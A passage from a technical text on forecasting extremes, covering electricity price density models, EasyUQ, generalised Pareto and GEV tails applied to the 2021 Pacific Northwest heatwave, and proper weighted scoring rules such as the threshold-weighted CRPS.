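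Quantile regression needs few coefficients, so it can learn from a short recent window, but the tail is then poorly determined. For a given hour, a 182-day window contains on average fewer than two outcomes below the 1% quantile, and the method gives no information about outcomes beyond the most extreme quantile it fits.

The short window mattered a good deal in Germany. *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (Hanus and Baruník, 2025) extended the German comparison to the end of 2023, which includes the energy crisis. The paper's quantile regression averages lasso forecasts from four training windows, the shortest only 56 days long, and fits 99 quantiles to the last 182 days. The paper compares it with the Johnson's SU network and with a new network that assumes no distribution family. The new network outputs the probability that the price will fall below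 each of 31 thresholds, with a penalty that discourages the probabilities from decreasing as the thresholds rise. The table gives the average pinball loss over the tail quantiles (1% to 10% and 90% to 99%). Both networks are averages of four runs.

| Method | Mid-2019 to 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 0.60 | 1.82 | 4.58 | 1.95 |
| Johnson's SU network | 0.54 | 2.50 | 5.98 | 2.33 |
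| Network with no assumed family | 0.58 | 2.34 | 5.89 | 2.34 |

Both networks were better in the calmer first period and clearly worse in each of the three years that followed. Hanus and Baruník attribute this to the networks' need for long training records, which slows their response to market changes. The Johnson's SU network may also have suffered from settings that its designers had tuned on data up to 2018. Over all quantiles, the Johnson's SU network showed the same reversal, while the network with no assumed family was already slightly behind quantile regression in the first period. A flexible shape learned from four years of data helps little when those years no longer resemble the present, and a simple density that keeps up with the level can beat it even in the tails.

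Their comparison also makes the networks' earlier lead look smaller. For the period up to 2020, Marcjasz and colleagues had reported a CRPS of 1.66 for this type of quantile regression. A later implementation of the same method scored 1.35 on the same period, close to the 1.33 that Hanus and Baruník obtained for the Johnson's SU network. They suspect the scores differ because the two versions estimated the lasso differently. Changing the implementation thus changed the score by more than switching between a normal and a Johnson's SU output did.

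### Isotonic distributional regression and EasyUQ

*Isotonic Distributional Regression* by Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019) introduced a method that assumes no parametric family or linear relationship and has no settings to tune. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* by Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2023) applies it to the simplest case, turning an archive of single-value forecasts and their outcomes into predictive distributions.

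The method assumes only that a higher forecast never makes a low outcome more likely. If F_x(y) is the probability of an outcome at or below y when the forecast is x, then F_x(y) ≥ F_x′(y) whenever x ≤ x′. For each threshold y, the method chooses the probabilities that minimize squared error on the archive while satisfying this constraint.

Suppose the archive contains five forecasts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 euros, and the price turned out negative only after the forecasts of 10 and 30. If 1 marks a negative price, the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The method requires that the probability of a negative price never increase with the forecast, and the step from 0 to 1 between 20 and 30 violates this. The method therefore pools those two cases and gives each their average, so the fitted probabilities become 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. Repeating this for every price threshold gives a full distribution for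 each forecast. The forecaster doesn't have to specify where the skew begins, because the fitted distributions are skewed wherever past outcomes were.

Among all sets of distributions that obey the rule, this one has the lowest CRPS on the archive. It is also the best there by every proper score for quantiles or for the probability of exceeding a threshold. It may not be the best on new data, where its performance depends on how many past cases lie near the current forecast.

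Walz and colleagues compared EasyUQ with a version of conformal prediction, a general technique for adding uncertainty to single-value forecasts. The distributions in this version are nearly identical except for a shift along the axis, so the comparison is close to a direct test of constant shape. For upper-air temperature three days ahead, over nearly three million forecasts worldwide, the constant-shape version had a CRPS of 0.731 and EasyUQ 0.736. For daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport one day ahead, the constant-shape version scored 0.850, even after Walz and colleagues moved all its probability for negative rainfall to zero, and EasyUQ scored 0.732. ECMWF's 51-member ensemble scored 0.752 without statistical correction. Temperature errors have much the same distribution at every forecast level, but rainfall errors vary because they are usually small when almost no rain is forecast and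 can be large in either direction when the forecast is 12 millimetres.

The ordering rule fails when the distribution widens in both directions as the forecast level rises. Suppose the true distribution is N(20, 5²) when the forecast is 20 euros and N(40, 30²) when it is 40. A negative price then has a probability of 0.003% at the lower forecast and 9.1% at the higher one. EasyUQ does not allow this probability to rise with the forecast, so with equal numbers of past cases at the two levels it will give both about 4.6%, which is far too high at the lower forecast and half the correct value at the higher one. Walz and colleagues argue that violations are usually minor, because the spread tends to vary mildly and the distributions then cross only in the far tail. This is reassuring for the average score, but less so for forecasting extremes, which lie in the far tail.

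More seriously, EasyUQ reweights past outcomes, so it cannot assign any probability above the largest or below the smallest outcome in its training data. No Canadian temperature had reached 49.6 °C before June 2021, so EasyUQ trained on earlier Canadian data would have given the Lytton record zero probability, however high the forecast was. The predictive distribution also stops changing once the forecast exceeds the highest forecast in the training data.

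Walz and colleagues offer a smooth version that spreads each past outcome into a small bell curve, called a kernel, which puts some probability beyond the record. The amount of probability beyond the record depends almost entirely on the kernel. Suppose the largest past outcome has a weight of 2% and the kernel has a width of 3 units. Counting that outcome's kernel alone, the chance of a value more than 15 units above the record is about one in 170 million with a normal kernel and one in 6,500 with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The archive contains hardly any evidence for choosing between these two figures. Extreme value distributions are a better-founded way to extend the tail.

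### When the family hardly matters

Some evidence suggests that forecasters spend too much time choosing a density. The density families that Baggio and Muzy tried for rain scored similarly, and an earlier study of theirs found the same for wind. Any reasonable family can follow a predictable change in location and spread.

Their result covers only rain families that put a separate probability on no rain, so each could already change its shape from hour to hour. They also chose only families that respect the physical limits of the variable, so they did not test a normal density, which allows negative rain. Baggio and Muzy caution that similar scores mean only that they could not distinguish the families with their data, and that a different score or task might rank them differently.

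Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for weather forecasts over Europe in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*. They added uncertainty to forecasts from Pangu-Weather in two ways, with EasyUQ and with a neural network that outputs a normal density. They trained both on 2018 to 2021 and tested them on 2022, for five variables and three ranges of lead time. The normal density had the lower CRPS in all fifteen combinations, by between 1% and 11%, even though EasyUQ could learn any shape. The network's advantage probably came from its inputs. It used the location and Pangu-Weather's forecasts of other variables at the same vertical level, whereas EasyUQ has no straightforward way to use anything except the forecast of the variable itself. EasyUQ was also fitted separately for each location and lead time, with only about 1,460 past cases for each fit.

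Prices fit this view less well. In Spain, the normal density's loss at the 1% quantile was about 60% higher than that of a constant-shape Johnson's SU. The choice of density family seems to matter most when large errors tend to go in one direction, as they do when a supply curve is steep on one side, and when the forecaster cares about a quantile far from the centre.

### The risk of overfitting the shape

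Shape parameters are harder to estimate than location and spread because they depend on the few values in the tails. In a sample of 50 values from a normal distribution, the estimated mean is typically off by 14% of a standard deviation and the estimated standard deviation by 10%. The estimated skewness, whose true value is zero, is typically off by 0.34, enough to make a symmetric distribution look lopsided. A regression that lets skewness vary with the wind forecast must also estimate it for strong wind forecasts, where there may be no more than 50 days of data.

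The number of coefficients also grows quickly. The model in Ciarreta and colleagues has close to 200 candidate inputs for each parameter, so the version with four varying parameters has more candidate coefficients than the 730 days of data used to fit it. The lasso drops most of them, but it can still keep some that fit the data by chance.

One defence is to penalise extra inputs to the shape parameters. *Online Distributional Regression* (2024), which updates a GAMLSS model as each new observation arrives, recommends a stricter penalty for the scale, skewness and tail weight than for the location. Marcjasz and colleagues likewise let the penalty's strength differ between the four Johnson's SU parameters in their network, so that each could use a different amount of the input information.

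Updating the density after a single extreme is especially difficult because one very low price cannot show whether the spread has grown, the left tail has lengthened or both tails have become heavier. *Online Distributional Regression* reports that its algorithm tends to make the largest change to whichever parameter it updates first, so the update order can determine whether the next forecast is wider, more skewed or heavier-tailed. If the location adapts too fast, the centre of the forecast follows recent prices so closely that the remaining errors look small, and the model underestimates the spread just when the market has become volatile.

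## Setting the tail beyond the largest value on record

Extreme value theory gives forecasters a firmer basis for setting the tail than an arbitrary kernel does. The extremes of very different distributions tend to follow the same few curves, so a forecaster can fit one of those curves to the largest recorded values and extend it beyond the record.

### Two distributions for extremes

The first of these curves describes maxima, such as the hottest day of each year. Take the largest of many independent values from the same distribution. If its distribution, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable form as the number of values grows, that form is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

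P(maximum ≤ y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ is the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape parameter, which controls the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls like a power of y. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(y − μ)/σ)) and the tail falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper bound of μ − σ/ξ, and anything higher has probability zero. Maxima from a t-distribution lead to a positive ξ, those from a normal distribution to a ξ of zero, and those from a uniform distribution to a negative ξ.

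Yearly maxima waste data, because a summer with five very hot days counts only once. The peaks-over-threshold method uses every value above a high threshold t. For a high enough threshold, the excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(Y > t + x | Y > t) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The shape ξ is the same as for the maxima, but the scale σ is generally different. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper bound at t − σ/ξ. To complete a predictive distribution, the forecaster keeps the usual density below t and, above t, multiplies this formula by the probability of exceeding t.

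The tail's shape parameter depends on what the forecaster knows. In the earlier example of an exponential outcome with a random rate D, a forecaster who never sees D should use a tail that is exactly generalised Pareto with shape 1/4 and scale 1, while one who sees D should use a shape of zero. A shape estimated from the pooled record therefore describes how often extremes occur overall, and may be wrong for any particular day.

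### How far the upper bound can move

Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, fitted a generalised Pareto to daily maximum temperatures in Milan from June to September, 1991 to 2023. Their threshold of 34 °C left 169 of 3,140 days, or 5.4%. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, gave a shape of −0.34 and a scale of 1.65. The upper bound is then

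34 + 1.65/0.34 = 38.85 °C,

about half a degree above the city's record of 38.3 °C, set in August 2003. A second standard method gave a shape of −0.29 and a scale of 1.59, which puts the bound near 39.5 °C. That looks like a small disagreement, but a day above 39 °C is impossible under the first fit and would occur about once in 660 summers under the second.

We cannot tell from the data which is right. The maximum likelihood estimate of the shape has a standard error of roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. For Milan this is 0.66/13, or 0.05, the same as the gap between the two estimates. If we keep the scale at 1.65 and move the shape to −0.16, the top of Padoan and Rizzelli's 95% interval, the bound rises to 44.3 °C. This overstates the uncertainty, because fitted shapes and scales tend to offset each other. Padoan and Rizzelli's Bayesian analysis, which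 weighs all plausible pairs of parameters, put the bound between 38.4 and 42.5 °C with 95% probability.

Averaging over plausible parameter values, instead of using only the best estimates, matters most in the far tail. At the most extreme level that Padoan and Rizzelli considered, a temperature exceeded on about one summer day in 1,000, the maximum likelihood fit puts the next such peak between 37.6 and 38.4 °C, while the Bayesian interval runs from 37.4 to 41.6 °C. A forecaster who treats the estimated upper bound as exact will rule out some temperatures that could occur.

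### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold leaves fewer values for fitting the tail. With a quarter as many hot days, the standard error of the shape parameter for Milan would double to 0.10. A lower threshold adds values, but the generalised Pareto approximation holds only far out in the tail.

If the threshold is too low, the fitted tail may have a finite upper bound that doesn't reflect any physical limit. A normal distribution, for example, has no upper bound and a limiting shape of zero, but the generalised Pareto that matches the mean and variance of its top 5% has a shape of −0.13 and ends 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. Matching the top 1% instead gives a shape of −0.09 and a bound at 6.3 standard deviations.

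One check on the choice of threshold uses a property called threshold stability. If the generalised Pareto holds above t, it also holds above any higher threshold t*, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(t* − t). For Milan, moving from 34 to 36 °C should lower the scale from 1.65 to 0.97 and leave the bound at 38.85. If the estimated shape drifts as the threshold rises, the original threshold was probably too low.

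### Letting the tail follow the forecast

A tail fitted to the whole record gives the same probabilities every day. Padoan and Rizzelli also describe a version for time series, which divides each forecast error by the forecast's spread and fits the generalised Pareto to the results. Suppose these scaled errors exceed 1.6 on 5% of days, and the excesses have shape −0.1 and scale 0.5. With a forecast of 40 °C and a spread of 2 °C, the probability of at least 44 °C is 2.2%. With a forecast of 34 °C and the same spread, the probability is one in 1.8 million, and the upper bound falls from 53.2 °C to 47.2 °C.

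So far, this density has a constant shape, but its parameters can also depend on covariates, the measured conditions that help to explain the outcome, as in a GAMLSS regression. Modellers usually let the location and scale vary and keep the shape fixed, because the shape is the hardest parameter to estimate. Yu and Tang (2025), in *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema*, let weather and calendar inputs change all three GEV parameters for daily peaks in electricity demand. In their case study, a GAMLSS model failed to converge. For the same risk requirement, their method cut the generating capacity that an operator had to commit over a year by 38% compared with industry practice. A varying shape is harder to justify for yearly temperature maxima, which provide far fewer observations than daily demand peaks.

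### The June 2021 heatwave as an impossible event

These methods failed most famously on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. This average reached 39.7 °C on the hottest day of 2021, up from a previous record of 34.0 °C. Using data from 1950 to 2020, they fitted a GEV whose location rises with global mean temperature. Its upper bound was below 39.7 °C, so the event had probability zero under the fitted distribution.

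The heatwave also exceeded the estimated bounds under other definitions of the event. Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, fitted each US weather station separately and found that most of the peak temperatures were above the bounds. For the hottest five-day period of the year, Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023), in *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, obtained a best-estimate bound of 33.6 °C without allowing for warming, far below the observed temperature.

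A hypothetical GEV distribution for the hottest day of the year, with a location of 31 °C, a scale of 1.2 °C and a shape of −0.3, shows how hard it is to allow for such a value. Under this distribution, one year in 71 exceeds 33.9 °C, which is close to the real record after 71 years.

| Shape | Upper bound (°C) | Level that one year in 71 exceeds (°C) | Yearly chance of 39.7 °C or more |
|---|---|---|---|
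| −0.30 | 35.0 | 33.9 | 0 |
| −0.13 | 40.2 | 34.9 | one in 3.5 billion |
| −0.05 | 55.0 | 35.6 | one in 8,100 |
| 0 | none | 36.1 | one in 1,400 |

Raising the bound to just above 39.7 °C still leaves the event very unlikely, because a distribution gives almost no probability to values near its bound. The shapes that make 39.7 °C reasonably likely also imply that the record from the previous 71 years should have been higher than 34.0 °C. The event therefore requires a longer tail than the earlier years support, which is why researchers disagree about whether to include 2021 in the fit.

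### Whether to include the event in the fit

Philip and colleagues included the heatwave in the data they used to estimate its return period. They assumed that it belonged to the same population as earlier heatwaves and was extremely bad luck, and estimated a return period of about 1,000 years, which means a probability of 0.1% each year. They also raised the possibility that feedbacks in the climate system amplified this event in a way that the earlier record doesn't reflect, in which case the method would not apply.

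Bercos-Hickey and colleagues argue against including 2021 in the fit. Without it, a goodness-of-fit test gave p-values generally above 0.2, so the GEV was consistent with the data, but the p-values fell below 0.05 when 2021 was added. They concluded that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution, because a stationary area of high pressure had coincided with an unusual stream of moist air from the Pacific. They advise against putting much confidence in estimates from a fit that includes 2021.

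The drop in fit does not show that the distribution was different. A one-in-10,000-year value from the same distribution would also spoil a fit to 72 years. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, tested this in a climate model, where they knew the answer. They took 351 locations with temperature statistics like those of the Pacific Northwest and found the largest heat extreme at each in 50 simulations of 171 years. Then they fitted a GEV to 71 yearly maxima, excluding the extreme. The fit passed a standard test at 350 of the 351 locations, yet at 64% of them it gave zero probability to the extreme that followed. They chose the locations for their very large extremes, so 64% is not a general failure rate, but the comparison with the 2021 heatwave is fair because we study that event for the same reason.

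The physical evidence also tends to support the view that the 2021 heatwave was a rare draw from the same distribution. According to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), earlier heatwaves in the region had similar ingredients, and the 2021 event stood out because several of these ingredients were exceptionally large. This does not rule out an amplifying feedback.

Selection also affects the estimates. Researchers fitted these models because the heatwave had happened, and ending a record with the event that prompted the study makes such events look more frequent than they are. Choosing the region to match the event makes them look rarer, as *The most at-risk regions in the world for high-impact heatwaves* points out. That study used predetermined regions, and the 2021 maximum in Alberta was still beyond the plausible range of the fitted distribution.

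The forecaster has to leave the event out of the data when judging whether anyone could have foreseen it, since that observation was not available beforehand, but should include it when forecasting the next one, like any other past extreme that could recur.

### Getting more from the earlier data

Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, left 2021 out of the data and improved the model instead. They fitted four versions to yearly summer maxima from 438 US stations for 1950 to 2020. When each station was fitted alone, with greenhouse gases as the only covariate, the 2021 high exceeded the estimated bound at 38% of stations. Adding drought, El Niño and urbanisation lowered this to 28%. Making the parameters vary smoothly across the map, so that each station's estimate also draws on data from its neighbours, lowered it to 10.3%. The full model, which also allows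 for a single heatwave striking many stations at once, lowered it to 3.4%.

This is strong evidence that the zeros came partly from not using available information. At many stations, the full model gave the 2021 temperature a probability between 5% and 30%, which would make it a predictable extreme at the level of a season. However, no one could have issued those percentages as forecasts in May, because the drought and El Niño inputs are averages over June to August 2021, and the drought index is calculated partly from that summer's temperatures, including the heatwave. The heatwave's influence through the drought index may be small, since drought shifted the location by only about 1 °C over the index's whole range.

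The 96% also includes stations in northern California and eastern Oregon, where the heat was less exceptional and hardly any station exceeded its bound under any of the four versions. The study had no Canadian stations, although the heatwave was most intense in British Columbia. Zhang and colleagues designed the model after earlier ones had failed on this event, and leaving out urbanisation alone would have raised the share of stations above their bound from 3.4% to 9.4%. The next unprecedented heatwave will therefore be a fairer test of the model.

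### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates run from a few years to never. Much of the spread comes from the definition of the event.

| Source | Event | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip and colleagues | Hottest day, regional average | Records to 2020 | Probability zero |
| Philip and colleagues | Hottest day, regional average | Records including 2021 | About 1 in 1,000 years |
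| Zhang and colleagues | Hottest day at each US station | Records to 2020, spatial model | Mostly 5–30% in a summer like 2021, zero at a few stations |
| McKinnon and Simpson | Hottest day at the most extreme stations, warming removed | 8,550 simulated years | About 1 in 100,000 years |
| Lucarini and colleagues | Hottest week at six locations, with 1.2 °C of warming | 1,000 simulated years | 8 to 1,000 years |

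McKinnon and Simpson measured each station's 2021 peak in standard deviations of its usual June and July temperatures, after removing the warming trend. They matched the stations with model locations of similar skewness and tail weight. For peaks above 4.5 standard deviations, only about 6% of the matching locations produced anything as extreme in 8,550 years. Dividing 0.06 by roughly 8,500 gives 0.000007, which they round to one in 100,000 years. UCLA's announcement, *Are extreme heat waves happening more than expected*, gives one in 10,000. Both estimates rely on one climate model and a few simulated events.

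Lucarini, Galfi and colleagues (2022), in *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America Summer Heatwave*, studied 7-day and 15-day average temperatures in a simulation of the pre-industrial climate. Near Vancouver, a week as anomalous as the one in 2021 had a return time of 333 years, which fell to 53 years when they warmed the simulated climate by 1.2 °C. Near Portland, the return times were 29 and 8 years. They describe the event as an unlikely but possible result of natural variability that climate change made much more probable. The most intense heat lasted only about three days, so averaging over a week or more makes the event look more ordinary.

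Even an estimate of one in 100,000 years does not prove that something is wrong with the model. McKinnon and Simpson estimate that the globe has about 30 independent weather regions, which gives 3,000 region-years in a century. If each region had a yearly chance of one in 100,000, the probability of at least one such event in a century would be 3%. At one in 1,000 it would be 95%, so an event that is very unlikely in any given place can still be very likely to happen somewhere.

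### Days ahead and decades ahead

The ECMWF ensemble showed that the heatwave was a predictable extreme five days before its peak. Forecasters could see the high-pressure system developing, which is information that a fit to yearly maxima doesn't use. CMOS Bulletin's *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021* reports that forecasts made a week before the heatwave began showed that it was coming, but not how extreme it would be. At least three days before it began, they showed record-breaking temperatures.

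The forecasts still needed their own fitted tail. Emerton and colleagues found that ECMWF's main forecast put the hottest area too far to the southeast five to seven days ahead. Even one to three days ahead, its temperatures were 2 to 5 degrees too low over large areas. A forecaster who treated the hottest ensemble member as an upper limit could have underestimated the heat, even though the heatwave itself was predicted. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted to past forecast errors would have extended the tail from the right starting point, the forecast itself.

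Nobody could have predicted years ahead that the heatwave would happen in 2021. For that summer it was probably an unforeseeable outlier, unless the seasonal probabilities from Zhang and colleagues hold up. But giving it a probability of exactly zero was a mistake, as climate models could have shown. Fischer and colleagues started from 930 simulated years, none of which had a heatwave as extreme, relative to normal variability, as the one in 2021. They took the five largest simulated heatwaves, went back between five days and about three weeks before each peak, and restarted the model at least 100 times with tiny random changes to the atmosphere. All five produced a version with a larger temperature anomaly than in 2021, and four also exceeded 2021 relative to normal variability.

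This method, called ensemble boosting, is better at showing what can happen than how often. A bigger ensemble will nearly always produce a higher maximum (*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, 2026), so the hottest simulated value is not an upper bound either. Fischer and colleagues also applied boosting to regions that had not yet had such an event. The model produced five-day heatwaves 6 to 7 °C hotter than any observed around Chicago and 2 to 3 °C hotter than any observed around Paris. They advise great caution because these figures come from a single model.

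## Scoring forecasts with an emphasis on extremes

After fitting a density and extending its tail, a forecaster still has to check whether the resulting forecasts beat the alternatives. Averaging a proper score over many occasions compares the forecasts overall, but extremes are so rare that errors in the tail may barely affect the average. Scoring only the extremes does not solve this problem, because it rewards bad forecasts.

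### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

For a predictive distribution F with density f and an outcome y, the logarithmic score is

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y).

It depends only on the density at the value that occurred. The CRPS uses the whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at or below z, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

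CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a single-value forecast it equals the absolute error.

The kinked-curve example shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose the price half a GW above the kink turns out to be −20. The probability of a price that low was 1.8% under the skewed price density and 0.05% under the constant-shape normal density with the same mean and standard deviation.

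| Score | Skewed density | Normal density |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score when the price is −20 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| CRPS when the price is −20 | 31.9 | 30.2 |
| Average logarithmic score over many such hours | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Average CRPS over many such hours | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The logarithmic score favours the skewed density, which was 11 times as high at −20. The CRPS favours the normal density, even though that density is wrong. The average distance from −20 is nearly the same for both densities, about 36.5 euros, but the second term is larger for the normal density (6.2) than for the skewed density (4.9), which has most of its probability between 20 and 25 euros. Over many such hours, both scores favour the true density because both are proper. A single extreme outcome is therefore weak evidence about which of two forecasts is better, especially under the CRPS.

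### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues use the Gaussian model, with a noise variance of 2/3, to show what happens when an evaluation includes only extreme outcomes. They compare the ideal forecaster, who sees μ, with one who always forecasts the long-run distribution and with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to the centre of the ideal forecast every day. The table gives average scores over all 10,000 simulated cases and over the top 5% of outcomes (those above 1.64).

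| Forecaster | Absolute error, all | Absolute error, top 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, all | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

By every measure, the extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the top 5%. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy.

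The reversal comes from selecting days by their outcome. On days when Y is 2, μ averages only 2/3, because much of a high outcome is usually noise. The ideal forecast is then 1.33 too low on average, and the extremist's is 1.17 too high. More generally, for an outcome y and noise variance σ², the ideal forecast is too low by σ²y on average and the extremist's is too high by 2.5 − σ²y. The extremist has the smaller average error whenever σ²y exceeds 1.25, which requires a noise variance above 0.625 for an outcome of 2 but only above 0.42 for an outcome of 3. The rarer the event, the more predictable it has to be for the ideal forecast to have the smaller average error.

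The same thing happens outside simulations. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's work on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, where those who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, point to two recent comparisons of weather models that still scored forecasts only when an extreme or a record had occurred.

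### Selecting cases by outcome or by forecast

Scoring only extreme outcomes ranks forecasts in the same order as multiplying each score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for all others. Gneiting and Ranjan showed that such a weight makes any proper score improper. If the true density is g, the forecast with the best expected weighted score is

f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz.

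If a score is multiplied by 1 for outcomes above a threshold and by 0 otherwise, the forecast with the best expected score is the part of the true density above the threshold, scaled up to have an area of 1. A forecaster who knows that only outcomes above 1.64 will count should therefore announce every day that Y is certain to exceed 1.64. In the Gaussian model, the correct probability is 22% when μ = 1 and 0.4% when μ = −0.5. Reporting 100% in both cases hides the difference between a predictable extreme and an unforeseeable outlier.

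Selecting cases by what the forecaster knew beforehand does not cause this problem. On days when μ is 1, outcomes average 1 and exceed 1.64 about 22% of the time, which matches the ideal forecast. The ideal forecast therefore has the best expected score on those days, as it does over all days. The extremist forecasts 3.5 on the same days, which is 2.5 too high on average. An evaluation can therefore focus on hours with a low wind forecast, for instance, because the wind forecast was in the information set.

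However, a competitor who can influence which cases are scored can still exploit the selection. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, describes a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems, A and B, by squared error, where B sees A's forecast before issuing its own. Suppose the agency scores only the hours when at least one system forecasts 20 mm or more. If A forecasts 10 mm and B forecasts the 16 mm it expects, the hour doesn't count. If B forecasts 20 mm instead, the hour counts, and B's expected squared error is 20 lower than A's. If the agency selects hours by A's forecast alone, B can't influence the choice, but A can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. It is safer to select cases by something that neither competitor controls.

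### Scores that emphasise the tail

Another approach is to keep every case and change the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, puts a weight on the thresholds instead of the outcomes:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

This score stays proper because the weight does not depend on the outcome. For the upper tail, the usual weight is w(z) = 1 when z is at least t and 0 otherwise, so only thresholds at or above t count. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes the score as the most extensively used of its kind.

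To calculate the threshold-weighted CRPS, the forecaster can raise every value below t to t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then take the ordinary CRPS. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) proves that the two are equal. Suppose a four-member ensemble forecasts temperatures of 30, 34, 38 and 42 °C and t is 36, so the members become 36, 36, 38 and 42. If the outcome is 40, the average distance to the members is 3, half the average distance between two independent draws from them is 1.25, and the score is 1.75. If the outcome is 25, it becomes 36 and the score is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. A forecaster who always predicts extremes would avoid this penalty for a false alarm if forecasts were scored only when an extreme occurred.

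For the price of −20, a threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only thresholds up to −5 is 13.9 for the skewed density and 14.8 for the normal one, so the order is now correct. Averaged over many such hours, however, the scores differ by only 0.01 (0.71 and 0.72). This score can detect an error in the tail, but doing so may take a lot of data.

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk adapted the logarithmic score in a similar way. For a threshold r, their censored likelihood score is

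CSL(F, y) = −log f(y) if y ≥ r, and −log F(r) if y < r.

An extreme outcome gets the ordinary logarithmic score. Otherwise, the score depends only on the probability that the forecast assigned to an extreme. For example, it is 0.01 if that probability was 1% and 0.11 if it was 10%.

They also proposed a conditional likelihood score, which divides f(y) by the forecast probability of exceeding r and gives ordinary days a score of zero. It depends only on the shape of the forecast density above r. A forecaster could state a one-in-a-million chance of an extreme every day without being penalized, so this score cannot distinguish a forecast that anticipated a predictable extreme from one that missed it. In *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, Holzmann and Klar (2016) show that adding any strictly proper score for whether y exceeds r fixes this. Adding the logarithmic score for that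 event gives the censored likelihood.

In the Gaussian simulation, the proper weighted scores restored the correct ranking of the forecasters. Above 1.64, the threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.018 for the ideal forecaster, 0.019 for the long-run distribution and 0.575 for the extremist. The censored likelihood scores were 0.164, 0.204 and 2.205, respectively.

Neither score depends on the shape of the density below the threshold, so both are proper but not strictly proper. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore recommends training models on a combination of weighted and unweighted scores. When the region of interest is a band, such as prices between 100 and 200 euros, the threshold-weighted CRPS can give different scores to two forecasts with the same density inside the band. This is because the score also depends on how the remaining probability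 is split between values below 100 and above 200.

### Point forecasts of extremes

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the evaluation of single-value forecasts, but Taggart found one. For forecasts of the mean, with forecast x, outcome y and threshold a, the part of the squared error that concerns values above a is

S(x, y) = (y − a)² 1{y ≥ a} − (x − a)² 1{x ≥ a} − 2(y − x)(x − a) 1{x ≥ a}.

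The score is zero if the forecast and outcome are both below *a*, and equals the ordinary squared error if both are above. With *a* = 20, a forecast of 10 and an outcome of 30 give a score of 100, while a forecast of 30 and an outcome of 10 give 300. The false alarm is penalized more than the miss because the score adds up the losses of users who act at different thresholds between 20 and 30. The outcome is 0 to 10 above those thresholds after the miss, but 10 to 20 below them after the false alarm.

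For forecasts of a quantile, the equivalent is the pinball loss after raising both the forecast and the outcome to at least a.

Taggart tested the squared-error version on 10,000 simulated cases in which system A was more accurate for outcomes below 10 and system B for outcomes above 10. The overall mean squared errors, 4.14 for A and 4.02 for B, were not significantly different. The part of the score above 10 was 3.53 for A and 1.36 for B, and the part below 10 was 0.61 for A and 2.65 for B. A user exposed only to high values would clearly want B, which the overall score could not show.

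### Whether weighting helps to find the better forecast

The usual way to judge whether one forecast is significantly better than another is the Diebold–Mariano test. Its statistic is

t = √n · (average score of F − average score of G) / σ̂,

where n is the number of cases and σ̂² estimates the variance of the score differences, allowing for correlation over time. If the forecasts are equally good, t is approximately standard normal in large samples, so values beyond about ±2 count as significant.

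Lerch and colleagues asked whether weighted scores make this test more powerful, meaning more likely to detect a real difference. They found that in general they don't, and gave a theoretical reason. Suppose the true density is either f₀ or f₁. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result from 1933, states that the most powerful test of f₀ against f₁ uses the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is

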